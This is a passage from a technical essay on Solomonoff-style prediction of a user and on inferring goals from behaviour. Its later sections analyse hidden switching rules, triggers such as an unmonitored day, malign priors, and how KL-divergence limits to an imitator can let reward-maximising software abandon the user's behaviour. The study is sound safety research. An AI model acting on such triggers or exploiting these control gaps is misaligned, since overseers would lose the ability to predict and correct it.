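2. The user wins with probability 1 − s by choosing 1, and s by choosing 0. The user's test program returns 1 with probability 1 − s, and the user puts the same question to the oracle.
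3. If u were above 1/2, the oracle would have to tell the software yes, so s would be 1. The user's test program would then never return 1, the oracle would have to tell the user no, and u would be 0. This is a contradiction.
4. If u were below 1/2, s would be 0 and u would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
5. So u is exactly 1/2. The same argument shows that s is 1/2, and the oracle can answer both questions with fair coin tosses.

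Neither player runs the other's program. Each asks one question about a piece of code and acts on the answer, so both always finish.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players built this way are in equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. They also prove that such an oracle exists, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. So when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach.

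### Learning to predict an unknown opponent

The players in that example know the game and each other's code. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) extends the method to agents that must learn. Its class of environments contains all those that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture over this class is also computable with the oracle, so the class includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

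Wyeth and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies. Their class contains every computable policy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and the best reply to that mixture. Programs that stall cause no trouble here, because the oracle assigns their missing probability to actual actions.

They then prove two theorems about what happens when such agents meet. The first covers a known game that repeats forever, where everyone sees everyone's moves. Bayesian players in such a game almost surely end up playing approximately like a Nash equilibrium. The second covers unknown games, where the players need not know at first that other players exist. Here the players use Thompson sampling, which means that each draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player is close to a best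 reply tends to 1.

These results are consistent with earlier impossibility theorems, despite appearing to contradict them. Nachbar's theorem, one of these, assumes that for every randomising policy there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives some minimum probability. The new class breaks this assumption. One of its policies queries the oracle on day t about what program number t would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere in the list of programs, so for each one there is a day when this policy avoids the action it would take.

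These policies need enormous computing power, but for some reflective oracles the Thompson sampling policies are limit-computable. A program can output a series of guesses that converge to the right value, though it has no way to detect when they have reached it. AIXI is not limit-computable, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, but approximations that come within any fixed distance of its performance are.

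A bigger problem for applying this to people is that both players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify and only speculate that it might suit members of a shared culture. There is no reason to expect the software and the user to resolve ties the same way. People also stop reasoning about each other after a few steps. A user who thinks two steps ahead and then acts is an ordinary computable source and needs no oracle.

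### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions with a mixture over policies and its environment with a mixture over environments. It uses both to estimate the reward that would follow each possible action, then takes the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't have to search through long plans. Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 and showed that, under some further assumptions, it approaches AIXI's performance if its policy mixture contains its own policy. They didn't construct such a mixture, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle.

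Meulemans and colleagues prove that for some universal machines, Self-AIXI never converges to the best policy, even when it has a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses include the truth. Their proof builds on the dogmatic prior, under which an agent falsely believes that other actions would bring punishment, and so never tests that belief.

Kim and Lee (2026) fix this in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by making the agent act at random with a small fixed probability. Given a grain of truth, the agent's expected reward then eventually stays within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable, with probability 1. Smaller tolerances require less frequent random actions. They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which predicts each action's total future reward directly, without a model of the environment. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before it and the tolerance is 0.1, their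 theorem allows AIQI to act at random in at most 1 in 1,000 decisions on average. The agent has to keep taking random actions forever, however harmful one might be.

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had suggested treating an agent's own actions as one more thing to predict, and Meulemans and colleagues develop this idea with their mixture over universes. Their agent updates its weights after each of its own actions as well as after each observation. An agent that refuses a request will therefore give more weight to universes in which similar agents refuse such requests. They prove that a Solomonoff prior always creates some connection between an agent and its environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

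If two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's. Whether an agent should count such evidence when choosing an action matters less for predicting a user, since a correlation is useful for prediction with or without a causal link.

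To ensure a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the reflective universal inductor, a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. Each query tests whether, after history h, the mixture gives the next bit b a probability greater than p. They prove that a consistent oracle exists, and that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth in every universe it covers, including universes with agents that use the same mixture.

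Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle doesn't reassign the probability of programs that stall, so the mixture stays closer to Solomonoff's. But before computing each bit, a program must fix the maximum number of questions it will ask the oracle. Agents therefore can't plan exactly over an infinite future, though they can plan further ahead and more accurately as time goes on. All the agents must also share one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can work for agents with different priors. The older reflective oracle is therefore a better fit for a user and a piece of software, since they are unlikely to start with the same prior.

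## Inferring an agent's goals with a prior over utility functions

A prior over policies can predict a user accurately without showing whether the user cares about the budget or just wants to get through the day's requests. To find out, we can put the prior on utility functions instead and use a planner to turn each one into a policy. Each of the user's answers then changes the weights of the candidate goals. The results depend on the planner and on whether it makes sense to describe the system as having goals.

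### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining a system by its mechanism (the physical stance) from explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this distinction into a comparison between two mixtures, one of devices and one of agents. Devices are programs that map inputs directly to outputs, as H does, while agents choose their actions to maximise a utility function.

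Some systems are much easier to describe by how they work than by a goal, and for others the opposite is true. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go takes few words to state. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as long as "keep the temperature near the setting". The user who follows H is also a borderline case.

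The two mixtures are

M_d(actions) = sum of w(d) × d(actions), over all devices d

M_g(actions) = sum of w(u) × π_u(actions), over all utility functions u

where π_u is the policy of an agent that wants u but makes mistakes. At each step it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. When there are two possible answers each day and u favours one of them, the average for T answers with k mistakes is

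π_u(answers) = 1 / [(T + 1) × number of ways to pick k of the T answers]

For a user who slips on 50 of 1,000 days, this takes about 292 bits, only six more than if we had known the slip rate from the start.

Each mixture begins with probability 1/2, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon, so specifying a goal takes 2 bits. A device reacts only to its last move (four possibilities) and whatever is in front of it (six possibilities), so its rule must assign one of four moves to each of 24 combinations. There are 4^24 such rules, about 280 trillion, and specifying one takes 48 bits.

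A short path reveals only part of a device's rule, and the device mixture has to learn only that part. The first move in a new situation takes 2 bits to encode, because the mixture gives all four moves equal probability. If the device repeats that move whenever the situation recurs, the mixture gives the move probability 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third.

The table gives each mixture's log loss, converted to bits. A lower number means a better explanation.

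| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning at every wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It was still nearly 100,000 times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture, because a device that only reacts to its surroundings is unlikely to reach that balloon.

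For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Agents with fixed goals had a loss of 132.9 bits on this path, so the device mixture would have predicted it better. Allowing switches adds little loss for an agent that never changes its goal, at most log2(t + 1) bits by step t. The same method could track a user who stops caring about the budget after a promotion.

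The method gave the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device. This figure assumes that one of the two mixtures is right, but guessing each move at random would have lost only 200 bits, so neither mixture explained the path. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, so the results show only that the method agrees with intuition in a few clear cases. Orseau and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to later work.

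### A planner inside a device

The comparison of 48 bits with 2 bits leaves out the planner. Orseau and colleagues gave the agent mixture a map of the grid and a way to find the best routes, and counted neither towards the length of a goal. A program containing both would probably be much longer than the 46 bits saved.

The omission matters more if the device mixture contains all programs, with Solomonoff weights. Some of those programs consist of a planner followed by a utility function, so every agent is also a device. If the planner takes c bits, then

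M_d ≥ 2^(-c) × M_g

and the odds that the system is an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long we watch it. If c were 1,000, the odds could still look overwhelming, but they would come entirely from counting the planner's length on one side and not the other.

A speed prior on devices weakens this limit, because a device that contains a planner also loses weight for the time it spends planning. The agent mixture is still not penalised for planning time. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, since a utility function can reward whatever a device does. They suggest compensating by giving utility functions the weight 2^(-2 × length) instead of 2^(-length). This may work, but we can't determine from behaviour alone how large the correction should be.

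Orseau and colleagues also propose putting Solomonoff's prior on the utility functions. This would be the universal version of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from behaviour. AIXI does the reverse, working out the best actions from rewards. The universal version is incomputable, and its hypotheses include every computable goal, however contrived.

### Goals that few policies serve as well

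Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, has a different way to penalise contrived goals. A LessWrong post about Kosoy's PreDCA protocol, a plan for software that identifies its user within a hypothesis about the world, gives the formula

weight of U ∝ 2^(-K(U)) / Pr(a random policy serves U at least as well as the agent does)

A goal therefore gets a high weight if it is simple and few policies would achieve it as well as the agent does. Taking logarithms gives a score in bits, equal to the rarity of the agent's success minus the complexity of the goal. If the rules for winning at chess take 1,000 bits and one random policy in 2^5,000 wins as often as a particular player, the goal of winning scores 4,000 bits. A table perfectly satisfies a utility function that demands exactly that table, but the function is so complex that it gains nothing.

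The random policies must come from a simplicity prior because the score goes wrong if every sequence of actions is equally likely, as readers worked out in the comments on the post. In that case, after 1,000 days, only one sequence of answers in 2^1,000 matches H exactly. The goal "answer as H would" takes little more than 30 bits to state, so it would score nearly 970. Under a simplicity prior, a random policy is H itself with probability about 2^(-30), so the rarity is at most about 30 bits and the score is about zero.

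This also limits how much we can learn from H about any other goal. Suppose the goal of spending as little as possible takes 20 bits. The policy "refuse everything" serves this goal better than H does and takes perhaps 8 bits, so the goal scores at most −12. A goal that balances useful purchases against the budget might take 25 bits, and it scores only about 5 bits even if no simpler policy serves it as well as H. A longer record of the same behaviour would not raise these scores. The chess player's behaviour is much better evidence of a goal because it is much harder to match with a short program.

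Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, prefers a variant that replaces the rarity with the length of the shortest policy that performs as well. A policy's score can then exceed the policy's complexity by at most a constant. We can read the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

One commenter objected that a powerful agent may have a low score. A program that searches for the plan that best serves U needs only U and a fixed search procedure of c bits. Its length is about K(U) + c, so its score is at most about c, however good its plans are. The planner caused the same problem for the device mixture. Kosoy agreed and regards the current measure as a toy model. A more realistic one would also have to count computing time.

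Inferring a unique goal is harder than detecting that an agent has one. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is exactly optimal for two computable utility functions, then in any small region of possible histories the two functions differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. A commenter pointed out that an agent's behaviour does not determine how it values outcomes that follow actions it never takes. If a user never approves a request over the limit, we can change the value of everything that would follow such an approval, and the user's policy remains optimal as long as approving becomes no more attractive. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested that a weaker version might hold.

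Kosoy expects exact inference to be possible only as the agency score goes to infinity, but an agent like that is already optimal, so software given that agent's goal couldn't improve on its decisions. Real people have finite scores, so some uncertainty about their goals would remain. Another commenter on the PreDCA post suggested that an ordinary person's behaviour serves happiness, as measured by certain brain chemicals, about as well as it serves what people would value if they were much wiser. The chemical goal is probably simpler, so the formula would favour it.

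### Other measures of goal-directedness

In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld combined the intentional stance with Bayes' rule for patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that this work did not specify how an agent with a given goal would behave. Without such a model, one cannot calculate the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires.

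MacDermott and colleagues supply one by making as few assumptions as possible. For each average level of utility an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They measure goal-directedness by how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A user who applies the limit on all but one day in twenty would score 0.71 bits per answer for the goal of applying it.

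They tried the measure on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they let a neural network search for the best-fitting utility function, because the network found a narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares of the area. The agent's actual reward function covered the whole area, so the goal that best predicted its behaviour was not the one it was pursuing.

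Contrived goals are a problem here too. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on other variables, such as where the agent ends up. For the user, utility could depend on the money left at the end of the month instead of the answers. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

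The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so an agent that always goes away from the cheese scores as highly for wanting cheese as one that always goes towards it. The agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues has a similar flaw because it includes agents that make mistakes every time. With only two possible answers, such an agent behaves exactly like a perfect agent with the opposite goal, and the formula for π_u gives the same result for k mistakes as for T − k. The goals of keeping to the limit and breaking it would therefore explain the user's record equally well. Kosoy's formula distinguishes these goals because nearly every policy breaks the limit at least as often as H does.

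*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes measuring ability before looking for goals. An intelligent agent would be one that tends to acquire things useful for almost any purpose, such as energy. We could then compare equally capable agents of the same design. If one ends up making paperclips and another staples, that is a good candidate for a difference in their goals. This is difficult because goals can affect ability. An impatient agent will gather fewer resources than a patient one, and an agent that wants to die quickly will gather hardly any.

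### One policy, several planners and rewards

All these methods assume something about how agents turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider dropping that assumption and inferring the planner along with the reward function. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy.

Even this information does not restrict the reward function at all. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns the reward function into the policy, such as one that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the reward that software achieves and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the software does, there is some reward function under which its regret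 is at least half the worst possible.

Three of their planner-reward pairs are especially easy to construct. The table shows these pairs for H, along with a more sensible pair for comparison.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Follows H whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what H does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
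| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what H does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do the opposite, and always fails |
| Reasons fairly well about spending | Higher when money goes on useful things | Uses the limit as a rough way to spend sensibly |

All four pairs predict the same answers, but they would lead helpful software to act differently. Under the sensible pair, it might suggest approving an unusually good purchase just over the limit. If the user acts from habit and wants nothing, any decision is as good as any other. If the user wants to do what they already do, the software should copy H, including any mistakes in it. If the user always fails to get what they want, the software should approve everything over the limit and refuse everything under it.

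*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative probability of the two theories. This rarely matters in physics, because either theory gives the right predictions, but it matters a great deal for preferences, because software may act on the reward function it infers. A commenter gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. The person may want coffee, or may want to give it up but be unable to wake up without it. An observer could just as easily treat the same person's refusal to try heroin as a mistake, since the person would probably want more after trying it.

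### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Occam's razor doesn't rule out these three pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, but prove that they are among the simplest pairs that fit the policy.

The proof has two steps. If we have any pair (p, R) that produces the policy π, we can obtain π by running the planner on the reward function. This takes a short instruction of, say, a bits, so

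K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

In the other direction, we can build each degenerate pair from π with another short instruction of b bits. For the planner that ignores rewards, the instruction is "output π, whatever the reward function". Hence

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every pair that produces π, including the simplest. If a and b are both 10 bits, every pair that produces H takes at least 20 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 40. Even if a person's full policy takes a billion bits, the degenerate pairs are within 20 bits of the minimum.

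This is consistent with the fact that a goal can be much shorter than a list of the behaviour it produces, because K(π) is the length of the shortest program for the policy, and that program need not be a list. The shortest program for a chess player's policy may well contain the rules of chess and a search through possible moves. The degenerate planner runs that whole program, and under this interpretation the player's moves are a habit.

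Reversing a sensible pair is just as easy. If p(R) = π, we can replace R with −R and use a planner that flips the sign of the rewards before it plans, which gives the same policy π. If these two changes take 5 bits, the reversed pair has at least 1/32 of the sensible pair's weight, and observing more behaviour can't reduce that share because both pairs predict the same behaviour. For software that makes decisions on a user's behalf, a 3% chance that the user wants the exact opposite is a large risk.

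The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. One can design a universal machine on which the sensible pair has a one-bit program and every other pair has a very long one, but to design it we would already need to know which pair is sensible.

The theorem puts the degenerate pairs near the minimum, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must separate such effects from what people really want. Judgements about this vary between cultures, and one person's can depend on the order of the questions.

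This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but it may be wrong if people's behaviour really does come from something like a planner and a reward function. The shortest program for their policy might then contain both, and the sensible pair could be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Even so, an observer who relied on simplicity would have to choose among pairs of nearly equal length, including the reversed pair.

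Counting running time does not break the tie. The planner that ignores rewards takes no longer than the policy itself. The planner that picks the highest immediate reward has to run H twice for each request, once for each possible answer, but doubling the time adds only one bit under Levin's measure. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even this extra bit disappears if the planner can read the reward function's code and recognise that it contains H.

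Restricting only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table. But a mixed pair could treat some of the user's decisions as habits and the rest as exactly what the user wanted, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

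### What an observer has to assume

People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

The most familiar assumption is that people choose what they prefer. Economists use it to infer preferences from purchases, but it treats every mistake as a preference. A weaker version, noisy rationality, allows mistakes but assumes that worse ones are less likely. It works well when mistakes are random, but if a tired user approves every spending request on Friday afternoons, software that assumes noisy rationality may infer that the user values Friday spending.

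Researchers have tried to model such systematic errors directly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. They also describe a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. They consider this method promising, but it escapes their result only by assuming that the true planner is close to the starting point. Kosoy's formula instead assumes that an agent's goals are things it is unusually good at achieving. This excludes the reversed pair, but the formula could misjudge someone who has wanted to stop smoking for 20 years and has never managed it.

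Armstrong later developed a research agenda for turning a person's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* explains that under this agenda, people would supply the assumptions and definitions, and the AI would do most of the inference.

Evidence from inside the agent could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls, so whoever has the better hand will win the money. Perhaps she wants the money, and calls because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above 1/2. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and calls because she estimates from his behaviour that her chance is below 1/2. The two reward functions are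 exact opposites and both lead her to call, but the programs behind them estimate her chance of winning from different evidence.

Reading Alice's program would therefore distinguish the two motives only if we knew what its variables stood for. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the variables in a human brain have no names. Asking the user about their goals avoids this problem, but the reply is another action, which the planner that ignores rewards can produce as easily as an approval. The reply is evidence of a goal only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly.

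Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, make the use of internal evidence more precise. They assume we know exactly how a system's internal state changes. They then test whether we can interpret those states as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and whether the system's actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs can be false as long as they are consistent. This test is much stricter than predicting behaviour, but it excludes any system that reasons only approximately, which would include the user.

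*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether we should look for utility functions. It rejects the common assumption that people approximately maximise one, and more broadly the view that preferences are the basic facts about what people do and value. Kosoy replies to this type of criticism that asking whether software serves someone well already assumes that the person has fairly definite values. On this view, a utility function is a useful approximation, and one could extend the theory if people turn out to have competing or changing goals. This is a reasonable defence of looking for a utility function, but inferring one still requires an assumption about the planner.

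## Short programs that hide a later change of behaviour

A complexity prior that includes a hypothesis H about an agent also includes programs that match H for years and then predict something different. The standard objection to predicting people with such a prior is that past behaviour can't rule these programs out, and that software acting on some of their predictions could do great harm.

### Twenty extra bits

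The switching rule is H with the added clause "from day 1,000, approve everything". H takes 30 bits. If the date takes 14 bits and the new behaviour, including the instruction to switch, takes 6, the switching rule takes 50 bits and has 2^(-20) of H's prior weight, or about one millionth. (The self-delimiting code would need 19 bits for 1,000, but a language with a short way to write powers of ten could need fewer.)

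Nothing the user does in the first 999 days can change that ratio. Both rules give each answer the same probability, so

odds of H over the switching rule on day 1,000 = 2^20 × 1 × 1 × ... × 1 = 2^20

The evidence also raises the probability of the switching rule, because it favours that rule over the coin-toss hypothesis as strongly as it favours H. If H is almost certain by day 999, the switching rule has a probability of about one in a million, which is a billion times its prior weight of 2^(-50).

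The two rules first disagree when a request over the limit arrives on or after day 1,000. Refusal by the user eliminates the switching rule, and approval eliminates H. The mixture should still include rules that switch, because people do change. For example, a promotion on day 1,000 might free the user from the limit, and the mixture can learn this quickly only if it already gives some weight to a rule that includes that change.

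The switching rule resembles Goodman's "grue", so it could be shorter than H on a universal machine whose basic operations are grue-like. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems for Solomonoff's theory that deserve more work.

### Adding up every trigger

Day 1,000 is only one possible trigger. For every day n there is a rule that follows H until day n and then approves everything. Relative to H, its weight is 2^(-6) × 2^(-K(n)), and the Kraft inequality limits the total:

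sum of 2^(-6) × 2^(-K(n)), over all days n ≤ 1/64

Programs that switch to other new behaviours, such as refusing everything, add to this total. But if each program consists of H, a date and a new behaviour, the same inequality keeps the combined weight of all these programs below that of H.

As the user keeps refusing requests over the limit, rules whose triggers have passed are eliminated. The total weight of the remaining rules tends to zero, because the weights of all the rules have a finite sum, but it falls very slowly. The table shows the rate when we write every date in the self-delimiting code.

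| Days that have passed without a switch | Weight of all later triggers, relative to H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/512 |
| 1,000 | about 1/5,000 |
| 1 million | about 1/9,700 |
| 1 trillion | about 1/19,000 |

Squaring the waiting time only roughly halves the remaining weight. If we describe each date by its shortest program, the weight eventually declines even more slowly. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, considers how long we must wait before the total weight of all later numbers falls below 2^(-k). This wait grows faster than any computable function of k.

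To see why, suppose some program f computed a safe waiting time for every k, so that after f(k) days all the later triggers together weighed less than 2^(-k). Then day f(k) + 1 has a short description, consisting of f, k and an instruction to add one. If f takes 200 bits, the instruction takes 10 and k = 1,000 takes 19, the description is 229 bits long. That day alone has a weight of at least 2^(-229), far more than 2^(-1,000), so f(1,000) was not a safe waiting time.

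*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) gives an equivalent way to measure the slowness. If a computable series of non-negative terms has a finite sum, then the sum of its terms from any point on, however slowly it shrinks, is at most a constant multiple of the corresponding sum for 2^(-K(n)).

Simple dates also get extra weight. A switch on day 1,000 has 64 times the weight of one on day 1,037, whose date takes 20 bits in the self-delimiting code. Hutter points out that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates, and that we often don't know when a sequence began. If the software has no record of how many requests the user answered before it was installed, it has to average over the possible starting points, and day 1,000 loses most of its extra weight.

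That helps with triggers that count days, but a trigger can also be an event. "The first request for more than a million pounds" has the same short description no matter when the count began. So does "the first day on which nobody checks the software's decisions", if the software's records show who checks them. Events like these are more worrying than round numbers because they happen when a mistake would do the most damage.

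### What a one-in-a-million chance can cost

Suppose the software now approves or refuses requests on the user's behalf, instead of only predicting the user's answers. If it always gives the answer with more weight, the switching rule does no harm on day 1,000, because H outweighs it a million to one. If it instead picks an answer at random using the mixture's probabilities, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of approving a request over the limit. The expected loss is a penny if that mistake would cost 10,000 pounds, and 10,000 pounds if it would cost 10 billion pounds.

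A user who slips one day in twenty makes mistakes 50,000 times as often as this. The switching rule therefore adds much to the expected loss only if its mistake would be tens of thousands of times worse than an ordinary slip. The number of copies in use also matters. If a million offices ran separate copies of the software and each received a request over the limit on day 1,000, we would expect about one of them to approve it.

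The figure of one in a million is unreliable because it comes from assumed program lengths, and a different universal machine could change those lengths by hundreds of bits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the precautionary principle applies when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. They are writing about advanced AI agents in general, but their reasoning also applies here. It is a good reason not to give the software powers that could cause a 10-billion-pound loss, though it does little to justify worrying about the penny.

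### The double penalty

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative to such agents called Scientist AI, which would build causal theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. One worry is that a theory could fit all the data and also encode a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this would happen, and call the combined effect a double penalty.

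Instructions for pursuing a goal make a theory longer, and just 10 extra bits divide its prior weight by 1,024. Elaborate goal-directed behaviour would probably need many more. Scientist AI would also use a neural network to approximate its calculations, and the network would always have less computing power than it could use, so any power used for a secret plan would make its predictions worse somewhere else. Bengio and colleagues add that the threat needs more research.

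The first penalty is why the switching rule has only a millionth of H's weight, but it applies only once. A thousand more days of data don't increase it, and a factor of 1,024 gives little protection against a disaster.

The second penalty could become much larger, because it grows with the data. A hypothesis that loses 0.01 bits a day through distraction falls 10 bits behind after 1,000 days and 100 bits behind after 10,000. The switching rule has no such penalty, because its predictions match H's exactly until the trigger and checking the date takes almost no computing. A more elaborate program could also put off its planning until the trigger. Under the exact Solomonoff prior, which does not depend on running time, even constant planning would not reduce accuracy.

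### When the change is not written into the program

Both the switching rule and the first penalty assume that a program has to contain an instruction to change. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* rejects the argument that a predictor that turns malign must be longer than one that stays honest, because a short program might simulate a world whose inhabitants decide for themselves to predict accurately at first and mislead later. The strategy would then come from their reasoning while the program runs, so it would add nothing to the program's length.

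Ordinary software can also change its behaviour without an instruction to do so. For example, a program might approve requests as long as total spending is below 60,000 pounds, and store the total as a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535. If one big purchase takes the total past that, the stored figure starts again from zero, and the program keeps approving requests when it should stop. Preventing this requires an extra check, so the faulty version is shorter than the correct one.

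The switching rule contains H, an accurate predictor that is shorter by itself. Defenders of the length penalty can reply that any program that predicts accurately for years must contain such a predictor, but this isn't true in general. A short program can generate a much longer one while it runs and then use it to make predictions. The longer program, written out separately, could take far more bits than the short one that generated it.

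The rejoinder has little force for a rule as simple as H, because a program for a whole world with intelligent inhabitants would almost certainly take more than 30 bits. It could be stronger for a complete description of a real person. If the shortest honest program for the person takes a billion bits, a malign program might be shorter, and then the 20 bits for a date and a new behaviour would be irrelevant.

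### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

Even a hypothesis with a millionth of the weight can matter if something is searching for it. Suppose a company trains software to maximise a reward of one point per approved request, as a rough measure of staff satisfaction. The software then earns the most reward by approving everything. To prevent this, the company might require the software to stay close to a model that imitates the user.

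Developers of language models use this method, and usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that the software's actions provide for having come from the software and not the imitator. If the software is certain to take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1/1,024, that action adds 10 bits.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail when the imitator is a Bayesian mixture. The switching rule illustrates why. Suppose the software copies H for 999 days, which adds nothing to its divergence from the imitator, and then approves everything. Its first approval over the limit adds about 20 bits, because the mixture gave it a probability of about one in a million. But that approval also eliminates H from the mixture, leaving only rules that allow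 for a change, so later approvals add little. The total never exceeds about 20 bits, even if the software approves everything for another 40 years.

The real user would never have done this, so the software's divergence from the user is infinite. Training an imitator makes the user's divergence from the imitator small, but KL divergence isn't symmetric, so this doesn't limit the software's divergence from the user. Suppose the user never approves a request over the limit and the imitator gives approval a probability of 1/1,000. The user's divergence from the imitator is then only 0.0014 bits per request. Software that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the user.

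The general theorem doesn't depend on H or on day 1,000. Let E be any event that has never happened before, U the utility function that the software maximises, and v any score below the best achievable. Once E happens, there is a policy that scores more than v by the mixture's own estimate and satisfies

KL divergence from the imitator < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(past)) + d

in bits. Here ξ(past) is the probability that the mixture gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues modify every program in the mixture so that it behaves as before until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it. The modification adds the same number of bits to each program, so the modified programs have a fixed minimum share of the total weight. No earlier evidence can reduce that share, since E has never happened. The product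 v × ξ(past) appears because the search needs it to know when to stop, and one can choose v to make the product a simple number.

None of these terms grows with how long the policy then lasts. If they came to 200 bits, even a limit of 0.02 bits per decision would, over 10,000 decisions, allow the software to abandon the user's behaviour completely. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend considering the total divergence rather than the divergence per action. A limit on KL divergence also has an advantage over one on total variation distance, another common measure, because any action to which the imitator gives zero probability stays impossible. With a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the flawed reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

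### Why simple new acts stay cheap

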